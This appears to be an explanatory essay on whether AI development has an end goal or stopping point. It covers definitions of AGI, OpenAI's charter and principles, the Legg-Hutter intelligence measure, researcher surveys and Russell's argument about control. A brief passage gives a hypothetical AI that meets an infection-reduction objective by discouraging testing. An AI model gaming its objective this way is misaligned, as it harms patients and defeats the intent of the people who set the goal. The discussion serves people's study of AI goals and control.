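# Does AI development have an end goal, and what would count as enough?

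## What would count as a goal, a limit or a stopping point

Artificial intelligence (AI) development is the work of building computer systems that do what otherwise takes human thought, such as understanding language, writing software or proving theorems. The aims that companies and researchers in the field name most often are artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all domains. Few say when the work would be finished. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed in *If We Succeed* (2022) that general-purpose AI has been the field's long-term goal since its beginning, but that researchers seldom write about what would follow from reaching it.

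By December 2026 the question has become practical. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several automatic checkers. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Leaders of both companies now talk about restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants laws that slow AI development, as he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence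 becomes relative to people.

### How developers make a model more capable

Any limit has to apply to something developers do or to something that results from it, so the steps of the work matter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), attributes most of a model's ability to one fairly simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He describes developers' other methods as ways to harness what the predictor has learned.

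This first stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to illustrate how developers score the result. The model is given the first three words and scored on the probability it assigns to "chocolate". If that probability is 0.5, the error is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69; if it is 0.9, the error is about 0.11. The average error over a test text is the model's log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower figure means better prediction.

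After pretraining, a model continues text well but does little else reliably. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a check determines which attempts succeeded (for example, whether a program ran or a sum was correct), and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. Developers then build a harness around the finished model, which is software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets it use the knowledge.

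Developers can strengthen training by using more compute, meaning more arithmetic, usually for a larger model, more data or longer training. They can also find methods that get more out of the same compute. The balance between these routes shifts. OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models in November 2026, and the commentator thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) estimate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022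 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. All these figures come from one test set of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts this.

If the figures are even roughly right, what a limit catches depends heavily on which step it applies to. If the industry had forbidden any pretraining loss noticeably better than GPT-4's in 2023, the rule would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the reasoning models. A limit on compute weakens over time because better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given result. Actual pauses have been just as specific. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

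### Summits, kilometre posts and speed limits

People use the word "goal" for several different things. One is an end goal, a state that completes the work once it is reached. A climber who sets out for a summit finishes the climb by reaching it, even if other mountains remain. Another is a direction, which has no such state. Someone who wants to get fitter can always get fitter still. When OpenAI's leaders write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", they describe a direction, because a smarter model is always conceivable.

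A milestone shows how far a project has come but gives no reason to stop. The Turing test has turned out to be a milestone. In its popular version, a machine passes if people who chat with it in writing cannot tell it from a human being. For decades the test looked something like a finish line, but nobody had said what should happen once a machine passed. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says the test went "whooshing by" and "not much about the world changed".

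A limit is a level or type of capability that developers are not to go beyond, either permanently or for a time. It applies whatever their goal is and whether or not they have reached it, so developers can hold to a direction and a limit at once, as OpenAI's leaders do. Limiting how far capability goes is different from limiting how fast it rises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to slow their capability gains so that safety work can keep up, while they continue to train models, and calls this pacing. A developer who limits only the pace will still reach any level of capability that is reachable, but later.

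AGI is hard to place in just one of these categories. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, companies such as OpenAI present it as the ultimate goal of AI research. But the same article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as "like a moment in time" and that people will probably disagree even about the year it arrives. If developers can reach AGI without noticing, they can't use it as a stopping point. Russell had already argued that there will be no one moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence, because machine abilities are too uneven to measure on a single scale. A search engine, for example, remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. Rival definitions of AGI make its arrival even harder to identify.

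### The parts of a stopping criterion

A stopping criterion is a rule that settles in advance when an activity halts. Medicine has a well-developed kind. Before a large drug trial begins, the investigators write down the circumstances in which they would end it early, because a decision made in the middle, with money spent and hopes raised, is easy to bend. Such a rule, whether for a drug or for an AI system, has five parts:

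1. The measured quantity. In a trial this might be the number of deaths among patients who take the new drug, compared with deaths among those who take a placebo.
2. The trigger level. The investigators fix how large the difference must be at each scheduled look at the data. They set the bar high, since repeated looks give chance more opportunities to produce an alarming result.
3. The action. They may stop recruiting patients, or withdraw the drug from those already taking it, or, if it works strikingly well, offer it to the placebo group.
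4. The release condition. This is what someone must show before the activity may resume, for instance that a suspected side effect had another cause.
5. The decider. In many trials a committee independent of the drug's maker examines the results and recommends whether to go on.

A rule with a part missing may still do some good, but disputes will start over the missing part. A pause without a release condition, for example, lasts until more people want to resume than don't, whatever they have learned in the meantime. Much of the current talk about stopping AI development covers only the action. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop", and in doing so asks others to help supply the other four parts.

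### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and worried that the last stage of building it might become a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a rival's having "a better-than-even chance" of succeeding within two years.

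The clause depends on the probability that a rival succeeds within two years, which is a forecast about an organisation and cannot be measured directly. One well-informed person may put the chance at 30 per cent and another at 70, and the clause includes no method for settling the disagreement. If people will not agree on the year in which AGI arrived, they can hardly agree two years earlier that it is probably coming. The rival must also pass tests of its values and its attention to safety, and the charter provides no standard for either.

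The trigger level, by contrast, is definite. It specifies a chance of more than 50 per cent and a time frame of two years, which is more than most later proposals contain. But OpenAI qualified it with the words "typical" and "might", so it serves as an illustration rather than a threshold.

The commitment to assist a rival is clear in spirit, but OpenAI left the meaning of "stop competing" to later agreements. The phrase could mean ending the training of new models, withdrawing products from sale or merging the two research teams. Any of these would end the race between the two organisations, but work on AGI would continue, perhaps faster, with both organisations' staff and computers behind it.

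The charter does not say whether OpenAI could resume its own work if the rival failed, stalled for ten years, or stopped caring about safety once it had OpenAI's help. It also does not say who decides whether a competitor is close enough and careful enough for OpenAI to stop its own work and help. By default OpenAI would decide, which is a lot to ask of any company. The obvious remedy would have been to give the decision to an outside body with access to both projects.

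The clause matters here because it is connected to an end goal. OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it added that it would "consider our mission fulfilled" if its work helped others to bring this about. On that view, it doesn't matter who achieves AGI, and OpenAI could stand aside without compromising its mission. The company relied on this reasoning for some time. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the arrangements meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

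In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared it with the charter and found that it no longer mentions stepping aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to ensure that they have "sufficiently solved serious alignment, safety, or societal problems before proceeding further". (Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend.) Of the five parts, the charter had a trigger and an action but no condition for resuming, while the principles outline a condition for resuming but don't say what would trigger such a period.

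### Three meanings of "enough"

Even a complete stopping criterion doesn't settle why its trigger should be set at one level rather than another. The usual answer is that AI would be capable enough by then, but "enough" has at least three meanings.

"Enough" can mean the lowest level of capability that gets a stated task done. Russell gives the example of sustainably raising everyone on Earth to a living standard that people in a rich country would consider respectable, which he sets at the 88th percentile in the United States. He uses the example to explain why investment keeps growing, not to propose a stopping point. The task would require annual world output to grow almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion. He says it would require no further revolutionary inventions, only general-purpose AI that can apply existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. Capability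 beyond that level would be unnecessary for this task.

A second sense of "enough" is that more capability would add little. It doesn't require naming a task, only setting a threshold below which a further gain is too small to matter. A spelling checker that misses one error in a million words is enough in this sense for nearly everyone.

People who worry about control usually take "enough" to mean the highest level of AI development at which the risk stays within what people are prepared to accept. Amodei holds a view of this kind. He rejects a halt partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He does not say what evidence would change that belief.

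The three can give different answers for the same system. Imagine that developers built a model to find a treatment for one disease, and it has just found one that works. The model is capable enough for that purpose. It is not capable enough by the test of diminishing returns, because many other diseases remain and a better model would probably find treatments for some of them. And it may already be more capable than is safe, if the biology that led to the treatment would also help someone create a new pathogen, a danger that Altman raises in his principles. Better safeguards raise the level of capability that people can have safely over time, while the level that a fixed purpose requires stays roughly the same. If the safe level is lower than the purpose requires, people can improve the safeguards, achieve the purpose another way, or give it up.

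## What AI researchers have said their field is for

AI researchers have given their field at least five purposes. The oldest dates from August 1955, when four scientists proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire studying what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) begins with the conjecture that people can in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" so exactly that a machine could simulate it. The scientists wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought one summer might bring a significant advance on at least one of these.

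Some of that work has an end. Researchers can work through the problems that only people could solve in 1955, because that set is fixed. Simulating every feature of intelligence would also have an end if somebody listed the features, but the proposal lists only seven research topics. Self-improvement has no last step, because a machine that has improved itself can try again. McCarthy and colleagues thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, so the field's plans included an open-ended process from the start.

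In a passage on the efficiency of calculation, "A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) calls a problem well defined if a mechanical test can show whether a proposed answer is valid, but it offers no such test for intelligence.

### Minds as the model

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first reasoning programs, set a more definite target in 1957. In a passage that Russell quotes, they predicted that the problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". McCarthy later described the field's ultimate aim in much the same way, and Nils Nilsson, another early AI researcher, wanted machines that could do the jobs people are paid to do. This work could in principle be finished, because the standard is human beings, who already exist and change slowly. McCarthy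 guessed in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years.

Matching every human ability is an aim with an end, but AI will not reach human level in every ability at the same time. Russell expects that by the time AI is general across all branches of thought, it will far exceed people in many of them, because computers have so much more speed, memory and input. A developer who keeps training until the model matches the last human ability will have gone well past human level in most of the others, so the finished model will not be human-level in any ordinary sense.

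Newell and Simon also wanted to know how people think. They recorded volunteers talking aloud while solving logic problems, then wrote programs meant to go through the same steps. Such a program is finished when its steps match the volunteer's. One can imagine a complete theory of human reasoning more easily than a complete theory of minds in general. Success in building machines has also given researchers more to explain. In *What do we want from AI?*, Fisher doubts that anyone can fully understand any AI systems except the simplest, and compares the task to fully understanding another person's reasons.

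### Rational agents and help for people

According to Russell, some early researchers tried to copy human thinking, but the field came to define intelligence as rationality. His textbook with Peter Norvig is organised around this definition. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, from a thermostat to a corporation, and the better its choices can be expected to serve its goals, the more intelligent it is. The idea goes back at least to the seventeenth century, when Antoine Arnauld proposed choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the best average value, weighted by their probabilities. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximising such an average.

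On this view, researchers can finish individual tasks. Once a route planner has found the quickest way across a city, given the roads and the traffic, a better planner can only find the same route sooner. Other tasks are far too large to solve exactly (Russell mentions the board game Go, with its 10^170 positions), but a best strategy still exists. The supply of tasks, however, has no end. Intelligence in this sense is also a matter of degree, and the work isn't complete at any particular degree.

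Researchers in a rival tradition judge success by what people can do with a computer's help, rather than by the machine's own abilities. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later developed the computer mouse, set out a programme for using computers to help people understand and solve complicated problems. Francesca Rossi, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), says in Brodsky's *Beyond big models* that "AI should augment human intelligence, not replace it." Fisher expects AI to be mostly a useful tool that helps people do things 10 per cent better.

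Once people have gained ten per cent, they can look for another ten, so the aim of extending human abilities has no set end point. Unlike the other aims, though, it implies a limit on how much machines should do, since they can help too much. Fisher does not want AI to make decisions that no human can correct, or to leave people with nothing meaningful to do. A system that did either would have failed as a tool, however capable it was.

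### A scale with a top and no mark for "enough"

In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined a measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's success in achieving objectives over every situation it might face. They called it universal intelligence.

They start with an agent in an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, over and over, as in a game that pays out points. Legg and Hutter scale the rewards so that their total never exceeds 1. The agent's score in that environment, V, is the total it can expect. Each environment also has a complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. The agent's universal intelligence is then

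Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

where the sum runs over all environments that a computer could reproduce. Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. This favours simple environments, in the spirit of Occam's razor, and it keeps the total finite although there are infinitely many environments.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 1 and a more complex one with K = 3, and an agent scored 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The weights are 2^(−1) = 0.5 and 2^(−3) = 0.125, so the agent's universal intelligence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475. Perfect scores in both would give 0.625, so the agent has 76 per cent of the possible total even though it does badly in the more complex environment.

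Even 0.625 may be unattainable, because an agent does not know at the start which environment it is in. In an example with a single move, the simple environment gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the complex one does the reverse. The best any agent can do is go left, which scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.5.

Hutter had already described the agent that makes the best choice of this kind across all environments, and named it AIXI. Before each move, AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has seen so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then picks the action with the highest weighted reward expected over the rest of its life. By construction, no agent scores higher. But engineers can only approximate AIXI, because no computer can run it. Running it would mean working out what infinitely many programs do, including some that run for ever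 without producing anything, and no general method can recognise those.

The scale therefore has a top that no actual machine reaches, and no lower point on it marks where a developer should be satisfied. Similarly, the temperature scale has a bottom, absolute zero, which no refrigerator reaches and which doesn't help anyone decide how cold to keep milk.

Someone could set a threshold for enough, say 90 per cent of AIXI's score, but it would be hard to defend. No general procedure computes K, and its value depends on the programming language used to write the environments, so two careful people could give the same agent different scores. The weights also don't depend on what anybody wants from AI. A realistic simulation of the search for a cancer drug would need an enormous program. Even if 100 bits were enough, perfect success at it could add no more than 2^(−100) to the total, or about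 8 × 10^(−31), which is less than a barely noticeable improvement at some much simpler game would add.

### What researchers told their own association

AAAI, one of the field's main scientific societies, asked researchers directly what they want for a report on the future of AI research, which 24 researchers wrote with Rossi as chair (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who responded, about a fifth were students, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and 53 per cent were in North America. People at the companies that build the most capable models were therefore at most a small part of the sample.

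Respondents had to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, quotes the result that 77 per cent put acceptable risk and benefit "over the direct pursuit of AGI", while 23 per cent chose AGI. The wording makes the majority's choice an easy one, since hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and a person could well want both. Still, if AGI were the field's shared purpose, more than a quarter of these researchers should have put it first.

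According to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 70 per cent of the survey's respondents also opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least 47 per cent must have ranked AGI second and opposed halting work on it (77 + 70 − 100). These opinions are compatible, since someone can think AGI should be a lower priority without wanting to stop research on it. The question also set a very demanding condition for ending the pause, because engineers can't promise "full" safety even for a bridge. A respondent who rejected that pause might have accepted one that ended once developers met a lower standard.

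The AGI percentages may rest on fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only about 55 per cent answered on reasoning and 31 per cent on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot). The figures are also old for this field. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent in the same survey thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. They answered before March 2025, when AAAI published the report, and some may since have changed their minds, both about scaling and about what to aim for.

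In another survey of AI researchers from the same year, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). This suggests that the reluctance to halt does not reflect enthusiasm for speed. Just over half thought that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI, which is more a prediction than a goal.

### The argument for dropping AGI as the goal

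In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should give up AGI as their guiding aim, rather than just rank it second. They start from the premise that AI researchers have a special duty to choose their goals well, because their results become products that affect billions of people. They then describe six "traps" that stand in the way of choosing well, and argue that talk of AGI makes every one of them worse. They also say that a better definition of AGI would not be enough to fix this.

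Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "illusion of consensus" for cases where people seem to agree because they use one word for different things. Salvaggio, a co-author of the paper, cites a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. The two moved through several meanings of AGI and settled on systems that can replace people in "cognitively demanding jobs", a definition that Salvaggio notes would cover a pocket calculator. The paper also argues that vague goals "supercharge" bad science, because almost any result can pass for progress towards them. For instance, it objects to researchers crediting a model with "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context. Salvaggio compares this to concluding that a bridge understands gravity because it bears weight.

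Researchers presume value-neutrality when they treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one. The paper's examples include universal intelligence, which weights situations by program length. That rule looks impartial, but whoever adopts it has decided that human needs don't count, as the cancer drug above shows. In the goal lottery, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or money. The paper cites the chance availability of chips suited to parallel arithmetic, which helped to revive neural networks in the 2010s, and OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

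Generality debt builds up when researchers count on a general system to settle questions they should settle themselves. The paper distinguishes eight meanings of "generality", from the variety of tasks a system performs to whether its performance surprises people, and most papers that rely on the word do not define it. Salvaggio's example of this debt is the plan to use more energy now in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis later. The last trap, normalised exclusion, means setting goals without involving the people they affect or experts in the relevant disciplines. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, although the technology was supposed to benefit everyone.

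The paper makes three recommendations to counter the traps. Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals very specifically. They should pursue many goals by many routes, which would mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. They should also include users, data workers, other disciplines and affected communities when they set goals.

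The premise that AGI talk aggravates all six traps has the weakest support. Researchers also fall into these traps when AGI isn't involved. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe how the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. That episode is a good argument for pluralism, but AGI had little to do with it. A better test of the premise would compare research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't, but the paper offers examples instead. The case is strongest for the illusion of consensus, because the term "AGI" is itself misleading.

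"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" concedes that it can't rule out a definition of AGI that avoids the traps it describes, but it rejects better definitions as a solution for two main reasons. People often embrace AGI because they want a single vision for the whole field, which pluralism doesn't offer. The words "general" and "intelligence" also promise so much that careful definitions are unlikely to limit what people expect from them.

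### What a distant aim can do for a science

One reply is that a shared aim, even a remote one, can organise a science. The Dartmouth proposal supports this, since its single conjecture gave rise to research topics that people still work on seventy years later. RoboCup, the robot football competition, is perhaps a better example. Its founders wanted a team of humanoid robots to beat the reigning World Cup champions by the middle of this century, and AAAI credits the competition with new experiments and theories about how groups of robots learn and make decisions in real time.

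But RoboCup's aim, unlike AGI, is specific enough that everyone will know whether the robots have won. It therefore meets the first of the paper's recommendations despite being distant, and nobody asked the rest of AI research to adopt it. The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks distant aims are useless, but a weak defense of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also allow an exception to their pluralism. They write in a footnote that strong consensus may be crucial when people must coordinate collective action, as in the climate crisis. Agreeing on a level of capability that no developer will exceed looks like such a case, so someone could accept the whole paper and still want one shared limit.

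The other reply is that many goals are even harder to declare finished than one. Fisher proposes 18 principles or goals for AI. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being met by some date, independently of the rest, the chance that all 18 were met would be 0.9^18, or about 15 per cent. People would probably also have added more goals by then. If the field must have one overarching goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose supporting and benefiting human beings, which is admirable but can be pursued indefinitely.

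They could answer that they never promised an end to AI research, only better choices within it, and that a specific goal can at least be met. That is fair where each goal has its own system. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays can stop improving it once the remaining errors no longer matter. The answer works less well when one general model serves every goal, as the leading companies' models now do. Meeting one goal gives the developer no reason to stop, because it can use any unmet goal to justify training the next model. Having several goals gives developers a point at which to stop only if they build a separate system for each goal or agree on a limit for the shared model.

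### If the field succeeds

Russell thinks AI researchers have mostly avoided the question that gives his essay its title, "What if we succeed?" One reason may be that, according to AAAI's account of the field's history, researchers learned not to speculate about the future after several "winters", when over-promising had led to disappointment. They left that to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. The money at stake also draws attention to achieving success rather than to what would follow. Russell's example, an almost tenfold rise in world output, would add about $674 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a permanent income of that size is worth 674 ÷ 0.05, or roughly $13,500 trillion today. If the rise were phased in over twenty years, it would still be worth about half that.

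Russell worries about success because people dominate other species through their intelligence. If they build machines much more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep permanent control of something more powerful than they are. Alan Turing was pessimistic about this in 1951, when he said that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Russell locates the danger in the objectives people give machines. Under what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. But people are poor at stating everything they want, as in the stories where the third wish is used to undo the first two. A machine that is very good at pursuing a badly stated objective can cause a disaster without having a will of its own.

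A hospital might tell an AI system to reduce the number of infections on record. A weak system can do little except suggest better hygiene, but a stronger one might discover that it is easier to discourage staff from testing. By the field's usual definition, the stronger system is more intelligent because it achieves its objective more fully, even though it leaves patients worse off. Progress towards the aim of building rational agents can therefore harm the people who set the objectives.

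This argument applies less well to current systems than to those Russell had in mind. Developers now guide language models partly with written instructions, such as telling them to prefer the answer that sounds most like what a peaceful, ethical and wise person would say. AAAI says most researchers would have laughed at this idea five years earlier, but it also calls today's methods extremely brittle. So the objective is no longer a single fixed formula, but developers still cannot be sure that the system pursues what they meant.

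Russell's remedy is for researchers to build machines that achieve human objectives, instead of whatever objectives the machines have. These machines would be uncertain about what people really want, and would therefore have a reason to defer to them. This work would probably not end either, because people keep changing their minds. But it would change what counts as progress, since a more capable machine that deferred less would be a step backwards.

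None of this means the field must have an end goal. Physics has none, and physicists do not regard this as a defect. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) answers the same standing questions afresh every five years, which is a sensible way to follow a science that nobody expects to finish. An engineering project such as a bridge, by contrast, is finished when it meets its specification. Researchers who want to understand intelligence can reasonably go on for centuries, but a company that trains a particular model for a particular use ought to be able to describe the finished product.

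A field can accept limits without having an end goal. Chemists will never complete chemistry, yet nearly every state has agreed not to make chemical weapons. The states that negotiated the ban had to specify which substances it covered and who would inspect the factories, which they could do without deciding what chemistry is for.

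## Human-level AI as a finish line

Matching human beings is the aim that looks most like an engineering specification, because people exist and anyone can compare a machine with them. But the aim is incomplete without stating which people the machine must match, and at which tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the companies' descriptions of AGI. Microsoft's refers to human performance at all tasks, Google DeepMind's to most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's to most economically valuable work. None of them specifies whether the machine has to beat the best person at each task, a person picked at random or some average. A program that translates passably between forty languages already does better than a randomly picked person in nearly all of them, but may still do worse than a good professional in every one.

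### Conversation and paid work

In the original version of the Turing test, the imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. He meant this as a forecast, but people have since used it as a pass mark. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran the game with GPT-4.5, which they had told to play a particular character. Judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right in only 27 per cent of games, which is worse than chance. A machine that passes for a person in a few minutes of typed conversation may still be unable to hold down a job.

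Nilsson's employment test, from 2005, scores progress by the fraction of people's paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" sounds like the same test with a lower pass mark, but the phrase doesn't specify whether to count work by value or by number of jobs. In an economy where 90 workers earn $20,000 a year and ten earn $300,000, the ten earn $3 million of the $4.8 million total. A system that could do only their jobs would do 62.5 per cent of the work by value but 10 per cent by number of jobs, so it would qualify as AGI only if work is counted by value.

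Fletcher and Khan describe an "Economic Turing Test" from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes for a particular job if it does the work without revealing what it is and the employer hires it. Mann would say that "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, has arrived when agents pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This threshold is much clearer than OpenAI's, but it will keep moving. Once machines do a task cheaply, as they now do arithmetic that people once earned a living by doing, people stop paying much for it and it no longer counts towards the threshold. An economy's most valuable work will therefore tend to be whatever machines still do badly.

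### Ladders, profiles and gaps

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced a single threshold with a series of levels. They grade a system on how well it performs and, separately, on how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one beats everybody. They placed ChatGPT one level below competent, as "emerging AGI". Scientific American pointed out that the framework didn't specify which tasks to test, how many a system must handle to count as general, or how to establish how well people do at them. In 2026 DeepMind published another framework, which divides cognition into ten abilities, including learning, attention and social cognition, and compares a system's results on each with those of a sample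 of adults. This produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, but others must decide which profile is enough.

A scale of AI progress can also gain new levels. In 2024, OpenAI drew up a scale with five levels, the last being AI that does the work of an organisation. Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged on it and whether a Level 6 was coming.

The psychological approach becomes a single number in *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of co-authors published in October 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. From a standard classification of human mental abilities they take ten domains, and each is worth ten points, so that a system with 100 points is AGI. GPT-5 scored as follows:

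| Domain | GPT-5's points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 |
| Working memory | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 |
| Visual processing | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 6 |
| Speed | 3 |
| Total | 57 |

GPT-4 had scored 27. The equal weights are a choice, and Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that the total can mislead. A system could reach 90 while unable to form any lasting memory, which would be a severe disability in a person. They also warn against workarounds that hide a weakness, such as giving a model a very long text to reread instead of a memory. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, takes the opposite view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might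 require a model that keeps learning, Brockman replied that what matters is whether the system behaves as though it learns. He regards it as a detail whether the system does so by changing its internal numbers or by writing notes in a scratchpad. By that standard, GPT-5's score of zero might already have been much higher.

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, distrusts any score that measures skill, because a developer can make a system skilled at a known task with enough training data. In 2019 he instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He therefore holds that AGI will be here when nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

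ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests, puts a system into an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions and leaves it to work out the aim. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) gives earlier scores of 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, cautions that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI. That is consistent with Chollet's criterion, under which solving one set of tasks only invites people to write another.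 The criterion can rule out AGI quite quickly but never quite confirm it, because someone may still think of a new task.

### A definition worth $100 billion

Only one definition of AGI, the one in OpenAI's charter, has had a large investment depend on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, using a definition that had been adequate for a mission statement but on which Microsoft was about to stake billions of dollars.

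The two companies' answer was to test whether OpenAI's systems had the ability to generate $100 billion in profit. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the test came from a 2023 agreement, and that $100 billion was the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the work-based definition, so a system would have to meet both. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029.

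A profit target measures a company's commercial success, not how capable its AI is. Suppose 500 million people paid $20 a month for a chatbot, and OpenAI kept a quarter of the $120 billion a year as profit. It would earn $100 billion in three years and four months, even if the chatbot did not improve. The word "ability" makes the test less precise still, because the profits did not have to exist yet. Somebody would have had to forecast them, and one party had a reason to forecast high and the other to forecast low.

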